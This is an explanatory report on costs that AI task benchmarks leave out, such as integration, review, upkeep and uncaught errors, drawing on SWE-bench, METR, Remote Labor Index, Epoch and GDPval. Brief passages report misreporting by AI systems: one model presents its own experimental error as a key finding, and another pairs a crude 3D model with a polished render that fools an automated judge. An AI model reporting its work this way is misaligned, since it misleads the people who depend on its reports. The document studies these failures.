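# Integration and upkeep costs missing from evaluations of AI task automation

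## What a task evaluation measures and what a deployment costs

Tests of AI systems on work tasks are one of the main sources of evidence on how much human work AI could take over. A *task* in these tests is a piece of work with a definite result, such as a reply to a customer or a checked invoice. In a *task-level evaluation*, researchers give an AI system a prepared task and score its output. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of such tasks with its scoring rules. The usual headline figure is the *success rate*, the share of tasks on which the output passes the evaluation's grader. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, as in the programming benchmark SWE-bench, or a professional who compares the output with a person's work on the same task, as in *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025).

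Some evaluators also compare the *run cost*, the cost of having the model produce one output, with the *human cost*, the cost of having a person do the task. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 a task, while an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model it used, a saving of 96% or 90%. The paper notes that people might still have to verify the agent's work, but its comparison leaves out the cost of that time.

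Evaluations of AI agents measure economic effects less often than technical performance. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents, the latest from April 2025, in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. Technical measures such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of the papers, economic measures such as cost savings in 30%, and any measurement over time in 5%. These shares are rough, because the separate figures for academic and industry papers do not average out to them. NIST, the US standards agency, says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice on draft guidance, that automated benchmarks are common but cannot meet every evaluation objective. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) argue in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*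 that a system's capability, the time it saves on a task and its value to an organisation should be measured separately.

That value also depends on how much of the task the organisation hands over. *Full automation* means that the system carries a task from request to usable result and no person works on the individual case. *Assistance* means that a person does the task with the system's help. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which tracks how people use the company's AI models, similarly separates delegating a complete task from working back and forth with the model. Many arrangements fall between the two, with the system doing part of the work and people doing the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) calls this *partial automation* and models a firm that picks whichever of full, partial or no automation costs least. In the model, which was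 fitted to image-recognition tasks, near-perfect accuracy costs so much more than good accuracy that partial automation is often cheapest even where full automation is technically possible.

### One task, from the benchmark to the accounts department

Processing supplier invoices is ordinary work with explicit rules. When a company buys office chairs, it issues a purchase order, records what arrived in a goods receipt, and later gets the supplier's invoice. A clerk checks that the three documents agree before the company pays.

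*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this job as one of 24 test tasks. The agent receives six invoices from fictional suppliers, the related orders and receipts, and tools for reading the records and posting invoices to the ledger. It has to list every discrepancy, post only the invoices that match in full, and submit a report. A program then inspects the simulated ledger, and the agent passes if it posted exactly the right invoices and listed exactly the right discrepancies. Despite this strict standard, the two best of fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) completed 22 of the 24 tasks in the basic version. The only cost of each attempt that a company would notice on a bill is the computing it uses, which is the run cost.

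But the people who built the test had already done much of the work by supplying complete records, written rules and tools that connect. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found much the same in three other work benchmarks. Each sets the task in a single fixed prompt, with no back-and-forth and no wider business context such as company policy, and uses data from which the makers have removed anything proprietary. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on such tests would not imply end-to-end automation of the professions concerned.

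*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) removes part of this help. In its invoice task, the AI model has to build the checking system itself. The rules are in contracts and company policy, and a simulated business user (another language model) gives specifics only when asked. The finished system is tested on 60 unseen cases, and the score for each case is the worst of three independent builds. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on this task in its best set-up and 26% in another, where it also had to write its own tests and optimise against them. GPT-5.5 ranged from 0% to 81%. Across all seven kinds of work in the benchmark, Opus 5 obtained only about 65% of the requirements the user withheld. Finding out what the company wants is evidently a separate part of the work, and benchmarks that supply a complete prompt don't test it.

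In a real company, even the records need work. *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (Kumar GS and Tanniru, 2026) describes 15 deployments of a finance assistant that answers questions about clients' invoices and payments. Vendors were listed twice or under several names, payment terms were in free-text fields, and some tax codes were missing. Preparing the data took more effort than the AI modelling. Both authors work for Finteract AI, which makes the assistant, and they chose clients partly for how ready their data was, so records elsewhere may well be worse. The *integration cost* covers cleaning and mapping the data, connecting the agent to the accounting software, giving it permission to post, and setting the approval rules.

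Once invoices start to arrive, a clerk checks each posting the agent proposes and decides whether to approve it. The time this takes is the *review cost*. The share of outputs the clerk would use without redoing them is the *acceptance rate*, which can differ from the success rate because the clerk applies the company's standards rather than the benchmark's. A rejected invoice goes back to a person. Some errors get past the clerk, and the company pays for the same chairs twice or believes it has posted an invoice that never reached the ledger. Zhu and colleagues included the second kind of error in their test by having the system reply "submitted" whether or not the operation had gone through. In the twelve tasks where this could happen, the agents completed 14 of 180 runs when the operation had silently failed, compared with 70 of 180 in the basic version. Stronger models may do better,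 but a clerk glancing at the agent's report would miss this kind of error.

Someone must also be responsible for the system as a whole. This *supervision* includes deciding which invoices always go to a human, tracking how often staff overrule the agent, and dealing with the auditors. Kumar GS and Tanniru send a case to a person when, for example, the vendor's identity is ambiguous, records are missing or the payment is large. They also note that changes to source data, data mappings, company policies, prompts and model versions can alter the assistant's answers after launch. *Maintenance* is the work of keeping the system working through such changes, and *upkeep* is yearly spending on supervision and maintenance together.

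### Where each cost begins and ends

Several of these costs shade into one another, and an account that puts the same hour under two headings will exaggerate the total.

| Cost | What it covers | What belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Run cost (M) | Computing or fees for one output, including the agent's own retries | Staff time spent prompting again after a rejection: error handling |
| Human cost (H) | A person's time on the task, plus any second check the company already makes of human work | Checks of AI output: review |
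| Review cost (R) | Human time to judge one output | Sampling past outputs to see how the system is doing: supervision |
| Integration cost (I) | One-off spending to connect the system to data, software, permissions and procedures | Repairing that connection later: maintenance |
| Supervision (part of U) | Continuing responsibility for the running system | Accepting or rejecting one invoice: review |
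| Maintenance (part of U) | Keeping performance up as data, software, models and rules change | Connecting a newly acquired subsidiary: integration |
| Uncaught errors (L) | Expected loss per task from errors that nobody catches | Redoing work that a reviewer rejected: (1−w)H |

A check counts as review if it is used to decide what happens to one particular output, and as supervision if it is used to decide how the system should run. The same person may do both. *Error handling* means finding, correcting and bearing the consequences of wrong outputs. It has no separate row because its parts are counted under R, (1−w)H and L, where w is the acceptance rate. Because people also make mistakes, L should include only the loss beyond what a person's uncaught errors would have cost on the same work. Wider spending on training and reorganisation, part of what economists call *complementary investment*,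 counts towards I only if the company undertakes it to connect this one system.

### The cost condition

Let N be the number of tasks over the system's life and n the number in a year. AI is cheaper than a person when

I/N + U/n + M + R + (1−w)H + L < H

The left side is the *end-to-end cost*, everything the company spends to get one acceptable result. Subtracting (1−w)H from both sides gives I/N + U/n + M + R + L < wH. The system saves human labour only on the outputs that people accept, and that saving must exceed all the other costs.

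Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use a condition of the same form. In their model, a producer gives a task to AI exactly when the full cost of acceptable output, including retries, review and expected correction, is no higher than the human cost. So if review and correction take as long as the task itself, no fall in the price of computing can make AI cheaper. They assume the infrastructure for established work is already in place, and note that discounted savings would need to cover any fixed integration investment. The term I/N leaves out discounting, which slightly favours AI because the company spends first and saves later.

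Invented figures show how much depends on volume. Suppose a clerk's work costs $6 per invoice, integration costs $60,000, the system lasts five years, upkeep costs $30,000 a year, and the clerk accepts 90% of the system's outputs.

| Per invoice | 20,000 invoices a year | 5,000 invoices a year |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, I/N | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| Upkeep, U/n | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| Run cost, M | $0.10 | $0.10 |
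| Review, R | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Redoing rejected outputs, (1−w)H | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Uncaught errors, L | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| End-to-end cost | $4.00 | $10.30 |
| Human cost, H | $6.00 | $6.00 |

On run cost alone, AI is sixty times cheaper for both companies. On total cost, the larger company saves a third, while the smaller one loses money. The *break-even volume*, the number of tasks at which the savings have repaid the integration cost, is about 23,000 invoices for the larger company, or fourteen months of work. The smaller company never breaks even, because upkeep alone costs as much per invoice as the clerk.

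The term (1−w)H assumes that a person redoes every rejected output in full. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same assumption in one of their scenarios, and it keeps the arithmetic simple. But H is far too high when a clerk only has to correct one wrong quantity, and too low when the clerk has to work out what the agent did, reverse it and start again. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives repair a separate cost, whether it means a fix, a new prompt or a full redo.

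L is easy to leave out because it often falls on somebody else. Lijo gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks. The tool saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later (18 divided by 0.03). If a company drops review altogether, R becomes zero, and so does the (1−w)H term, because no one rejects any output. The errors remain, and L then has to account for all of them. Full automation therefore makes sense where errors are rare or easy to deal with.

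### The argument in premises

The case that evaluations overstate real automation runs as follows.

1. Evaluators report mainly success rates and run costs.
2. Deployment needs further inputs: integration, review, error handling, supervision and maintenance.
3. These inputs are large beside the labour that the system saves.
4. They last, and do not fade after the first months or with the next model.
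5. Organisations automate a task only when the whole is cheaper than human work.
6. So benchmark scores, read as forecasts, overstate how much work organisations will automate.

Premise 1 would be refuted if a survey found that most current evaluations report acceptance rates, review times or total costs. Premise 2 is harder to refute, since some integration and checking nearly always happen. Evidence that human work needs just as much of both would weaken it. Companies train and supervise clerks and maintain their software, so only the difference between these costs for AI and for human work matters to the decision.

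In premise 3, "large" means that the omitted costs use up much of wH − M, the labour saved on accepted outputs less the run cost. Accounts from working deployments would count against the premise if these costs used up only a few per cent of that amount. So would evidence that most of the work in question comes in very high volumes, because I/N and U/n shrink as volume grows. Testing premise 4 requires repeated measurements, either of one deployment over several years or of successive deployments with newer models. Steadily falling spending per task would count against it, as would systems that could connect themselves to a company's software and reliably check their own output.

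Under premise 5, firms automate a task only if AI costs less, but a lower cost doesn't guarantee that they will. The premise would be false if many firms paid more for AI because it is faster or works through the night. If firms keep people on tasks that AI does more cheaply, that is consistent with the premise and adds to the overstatement, because those firms automate even less than the cost condition allows.

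Benchmarks can also understate what a system can do, so the conclusion that automation will be slower than success rates and run costs suggest holds only if the omitted costs outweigh that error. Brand and Burnham suspect that two of the three benchmarks they reviewed understated the models' abilities because the software around the models was poorly suited to the tasks. The most direct evidence against the conclusion would be organisations automating tasks about as fast as people had expected from success rates and run costs.

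## Passing a test and producing work that someone accepts

The cost condition uses the acceptance rate, w, while most evaluators report the success rate, s. The two are related by

w = s·a + (1−s)·f

where a is the share of passing outputs that the person would accept, and f is the share of failing outputs that the person would accept anyway. With a perfect grader, a would be 1, f would be 0, and the two rates would be the same. A grader that checks too little lowers a, and one that insists on irrelevant details raises f.

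Programming is a good field for measuring the difference because its benchmarks rely on automatic tests, while people decide what real projects accept. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The AI model receives a report of a fault or missing feature, along with the project's code from before a human fixed it, and writes a change to the code. The change must pass every test in two sets that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 as *SWE-bench Verified*.

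These tests check what the code does when it runs, but not whether other programmers can read it or whether it follows the project's conventions. A project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to merge into the official version, care about both readability and conventions.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In a study published in March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the twelve projects to judge such code. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

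The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested revisions, as they normally do. METR did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written each change. It made one allowance in the AI's favour by asking them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The projects' usual automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had already passed a set of tests. In the main analysis, it counted every change that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, which amounts to setting f at zero.

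Maintainers also disagree with one another, and a low acceptance rate might reflect only that disagreement. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, although on average they rated these changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

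After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their success rates (standard error 2.7), with gaps ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR concludes that maintainers would decline roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points, and acceptance rates were between a third and a half of success rates. The unadjusted figure is closer to w itself, but the adjusted one is a fairer comparison with human work, because reviewers also send people's code back for revision and the human cost H includes the time spent revising it.

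METR also expressed the results as a *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These estimates are less stable than the gap in acceptance because most SWE-bench problems are similar in length.

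In the invoice example, a gap of this size would cut the larger company's saving from $2.00 to $0.56 per invoice. If the clerk accepted 66% of outputs rather than 90%, redoing the rejected ones would cost $2.04 per invoice instead of $0.60, raising the total from $4.00 to $5.44. However, a grader that compares ledger entries may be much closer to the clerk's standard than a software test is to a maintainer's.

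Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some changes did not properly solve the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more basic functional faults in the code that passed. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved the acceptance rate, but more of its failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. A shift from functional faults to quality faults can lower the cost of using AI even if w stays the same, because tidying a working change usually takes less time than finding out why one doesn't work.

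METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It thinks that better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes. The study found a large gap between success and acceptance rates for models from 2024 and 2025, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the gap was widening or closing. Success rates rose about 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference had the opposite sign.

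### How far a rejected change is from a usable one

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, looked more closely at what was wrong with the code. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. After excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, METR's staff examined 15 of the changes by hand and found that none could be merged as it stood.

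The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and every change had at least three of them.

| Problem | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

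The last column covers only four changes, so the individual percentages mean little, but whether a change passed the tests seems to have been mostly unrelated to its documentation or formatting.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The cost condition counts the full human cost for every rejected output, so with an acceptance rate of zero it would show no saving. If a 42-minute repair replaces 78 minutes of work, it saves 36 minutes, before accounting for reviewing the code and running the system. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its reviewers were not the people who maintain the projects. Still, the estimates suggest that output can be useful even when the acceptance rate is zero. Review time can use up the remaining saving, and METR suggests that the low quality of finished changes may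 partly explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its own trial.

The acceptance rates in the two studies differed so much partly because the work was different. The human-written versions of the August changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the March sample, and the August reviewers also required tests. Both projects in the August study have hundreds of contributors and need strict standards to stay manageable. A small company writing a script for its own use might well accept code that reviewers on these projects would reject.

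### Work judged by a client's standard

Some evaluators have included the buyer's judgement in the score from the start. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200 per project; the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

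The AI agent receives the brief and the files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. When asked the simpler question of whether a reasonable client would accept the work, evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

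The automation rate is therefore close to an acceptance rate, though evaluators judge the work in place of clients and the benchmark leaves out projects that need discussion with a client. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rate had reached 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, which may score higher.

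Part of the increase came from a better setup for the agents. In the July tests they had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. At an automation rate of 15.8% and an average price of $633, sending every project to Fable 5 would replace about $100 of freelance work per attempt, assuming that successes are spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects. If an attempt cost more than that on average, the client would lose money even before counting the cost of checking the output. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the model would do much better.

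The benchmark's measure of savings assumes this kind of foresight. Mazeika and colleagues define *autoflation* as the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls when each one goes to the cheapest worker able to complete it. When an AI fails, the formula uses the human price and adds nothing for the failed attempt or the time spent discovering the failure.

It is hard to automate the check on whether a client would accept a piece of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and makes this decision, and set its strictness to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along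 with an attractive picture of the finished bathroom, which it had made separately with an image generator. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this, and current AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

These results show that an automatic grader can match people's judgements for models at one level of ability, then match them less well as models improve. A company that tunes a grader on one model's output may need to tune it again for the next model.

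### Work judged by an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a similar test on its own jobs in the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 edition tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research project planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

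In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the checklists that Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it, and a person would still have had to find and correct each mistake. The score therefore does not mean that the models were two-thirds of the way to automating the work.

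The missing third may also be the harder part. When GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such an experiment can satisfy many items on a checklist and still be worthless, because the error undermines the conclusion.

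A checklist score and an acceptance rate can differ widely. Suppose a piece of work has to meet ten requirements, and the AI meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. At 65% per requirement, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% it would do so 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the gap is smaller in practice, but the acceptance rate can still stay near zero through years of steady improvement and then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues expect a similar pattern, in which people hand over each task once AI reaches the full standard.

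Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test demanding, but the average score then covers only work that AI can't yet do well. Anyone who took that score as the share of Epoch's work open to automation would leave out the chart-making that Epoch already partly automates.

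*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November edition, no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, as before. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met Epoch's standard for contractors on a task that involved analysing a data centre. The same output can evidently be acceptable from a contractor but not from an employee, so an acceptance rate depends on the buyer as well as the model.

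### Graders that reject good work

The errors described so far mostly make the AI look better than it is. Graders also fail work that a person would accept, and OpenAI found many cases of this in SWE-bench Verified. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another problem, the description covered one fault, but the tests checked fixes for three.

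The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is enough to hold down the scores of very good models. But when METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, it found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. METR did not choose those changes at random, and OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that models often failed. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether particular rejected solutions were valid.

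The formula for w shows how common false rejections would have to be to close the gap. If a model has a success rate of 60% and maintainers would accept half of its passing changes, its acceptance rate is 30% plus whatever the failing changes contribute. Maintainers would have to accept three-quarters of the failing changes to bring that rate up to 60%. At METR's figure of about 4%, the failing changes would add only about 1.6 percentage points. The higher the success rate, the less false rejections can add, because fewer changes fail.

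OpenAI also found an error in the other direction. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the human solution or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, which means the models had seen these tasks in training. This makes their success rates higher than they would be on new problems. It may also have raised acceptance rates in METR's study, since the maintainers had already merged any human solution that a model remembered.

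OpenAI first recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks again had tests that were too strict or instructions that were too vague. Others had tests that accepted incomplete work, and human reviewers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If a model passes 80% of the tasks and 30% are broken, at least 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Correcting the benchmark could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

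Agents are also handicapped by having one attempt and no feedback, which an employee wouldn't face. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did better work when they could revise it after criticism from a second agent. Adding a critic increases only the run cost, so it is attractive where computing is cheap compared with staff time. But revision can only remove faults that the critic notices, and AI critics have the same difficulty with professional software as the agents they check. In Epoch's November tests, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A human reviewer would catch more faults, but each round of comments would add to the review cost.

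## The cost of checking and correcting each output

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded how long professionals took to judge the work in GDPval, so readers can estimate the costs of reviewing and correcting many kinds of office work.

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The cost analysis uses a public subset of 220 tasks. Others in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which was which, and rated the model's work better, as good or worse. The paper's *win rate* comes from these comparisons and is used as a proxy for the acceptance rate, w, in its formulas.

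On average, a professional needs 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, which costs $361 at the median wage for the occupation. The paper uses these figures for H. The professionals estimated the times themselves, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected them. For R, the paper uses the 109 minutes, or $86, that it takes to judge an output. Software measured this by timing each grader's first look at a task.

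The figure for R is only a rough guide to review in a workplace. The graders had to read at least two pieces of work and justify their ranking in detail, which takes longer than approving a single document. But mistakes are easier to notice when there is a good human version to compare with the model's, which a manager who has delegated a task to AI doesn't have.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times

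GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the paper, was 90 times faster than the professionals and 474 times cheaper. These ratios are simply H/M, so they imply a run time of about four and a half minutes and a run cost of about 76 cents. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that leading models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper, but noted that these figures leave out the human oversight, iteration and integration that real workplaces need.

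Patwardhan and colleagues then add review and correction. In their "try once, then fix it" scenario, a professional runs the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The professional always pays for the run and the review, and pays for the full task with probability 1−w. The expected cost is therefore

M + R + (1−w)H

This is the cost condition, but it leaves out integration, upkeep and uncaught errors. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 44 minutes less than the professional would need alone, so GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times faster. The same calculation in dollars gives $307 instead of $361, which is 1.18 times cheaper.

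The professional could also ask the model to try again before giving up. The second attempt happens only if the first one fails, with probability 1−w, the third only if both have failed, with probability (1−w)², and so on. With up to n attempts, the expected cost is

(M + R)[1 + (1−w) + … + (1−w)ⁿ⁻¹] + (1−w)ⁿH

The sum in square brackets equals (1 − (1−w)ⁿ)/w. As n grows, the chance that the professional has to do the task shrinks towards zero, and the cost approaches (M + R)/w, because the professional runs the model and reviews its output 1/w times on average. For GPT-5, that is about 2.6 times. The total time is 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster than working alone, and the work is 1.63 times cheaper.

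| Model | Win rate | Speed, model alone | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, model alone | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

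Figures above 1 mean the work takes less time or money than it would for a professional working alone. GPT-4o has the largest advantage when it runs alone, but it slows the professional down once the time for review and correction is included. OpenAI's later models run more slowly but save more time because people reject fewer of their outputs.

The figures for repeated tries assume that the model has the same chance of success at each attempt. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the others, a professional who kept retrying a failed task would review failures forever. Real tasks lie between these cases. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that retrying can get easier, because people adjust their instructions after seeing a failure and review faster as they get used to the task.

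The one-try figure doesn't depend on this assumption, but it may still be too favourable. The published ratios match the formula's results when it is given average values, which means treating accepted and rejected outputs as if they came from equally long tasks. But win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the 39% of outputs that won replaced less than 39% of the hours. If they replaced 30%, GPT-5 would save about 8 minutes per task instead of 44.

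### Ties, wins and usable work

Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's, which would exclude ties. They seem to have counted ties anyway, because the 39.0% in the cost analysis is closest to GPT-5's score for wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists three GDPval scores for GPT-5: 38.8% for wins or ties, 35.5% for clear wins, and 37.1% for a version without ties. According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard also reports wins alone and wins plus ties separately.

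Counting ties is reasonable, since a company would normally use work that is as good as a professional's. The choice makes little difference for GPT-5, because clear wins alone would still make the work 1.08 times faster. It matters more for GPT-5.2, which scored 70.9% with ties and 49.8% without. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times faster than professionals, so its run time is at most 37 minutes. At 37 minutes, trying the model once makes the work 1.53 times faster if ties count and 1.16 times faster if they don't.

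Some losing outputs are usable too. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to review GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the human version. They rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and thought 23% were better than the human's work. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker. A buyer satisfied with acceptable work could therefore use about 71% of the losing outputs. Adding these to the wins raises w from 39% to about 82%, and one try with GPT-5 then makes the work 2.2 times faster.

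That figure favors the model, because another expert would presumably also have overturned some of its wins, and beating one professional's version doesn't guarantee that a client would accept the work. Even excellent outputs can need corrections. One judge thought a piece by GPT-5.2 looked like the work of a professional company, but added that "we still have some minor errors to correct". The win rate measures quality relative to a person's work, so it can be higher or lower than the share of outputs a client would accept.

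### The limits that review time sets

Trying the model once saves time only if M + R + (1−w)H is less than H, so w must be greater than (M + R)/H. Even if the model takes no time, w must exceed R/H, which is 109/404, or 27%. The threshold for saving money is 24%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, is well below both thresholds, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, is only slightly above them, so it saves almost nothing.

If w stays constant, the same threshold applies to every later attempt, because each one costs M + R and has a probability w of saving H. Below the threshold, each extra attempt adds to the expected loss, which is why repeated tries make GPT-4o's result so much worse.

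Review also limits how much a very good model can save. As long as a person spends 109 minutes (R) reviewing every output, even an instant model whose work was never rejected would make the task at most 3.7 times faster (H/R) and 4.2 times cheaper.

Both limits depend on H, for which the paper gives two different values. A separate table of summary statistics for the same 220 tasks gives a mean completion time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) instead of 404 minutes. With the longer time, the threshold falls to 19% and the maximum speed-up rises to 5.2 times. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

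### The same calculation with a newer model

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the newest comparable score, 84.9% wins or ties in April 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models without publishing an overall score of this kind. For the next model family, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test that uses Elo ratings. These rank models against one another, so they don't show how often a model matches a professional. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score.

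The table below applies the one-try formula to GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI has not published new review times or a GDPval run time for GPT-5.5, so the calculation uses the review and human times from 2025 and a run time of 37 minutes, the upper limit for GPT-5.2.

| Minutes per task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Perfect, instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 4.5 | 36.7 | 0 |
| Review | 109.0 | 109.0 | 109.0 |
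| Redoing rejected work | 246.4 | 61.0 | 0 |
| Total | 359.9 | 206.7 | 109.0 |
| Speed relative to 404 minutes | 1.12× | 1.95× | 3.7× |

The time saved per task grows from 44 minutes to 197 over seven months of published results. With repeated tries, GPT-5.5 would make the work about 2.4 times faster. One try would make it about 2.5 times cheaper, assuming the run costs 1% of the human price, which is the upper limit OpenAI gives for GPT-5.2.

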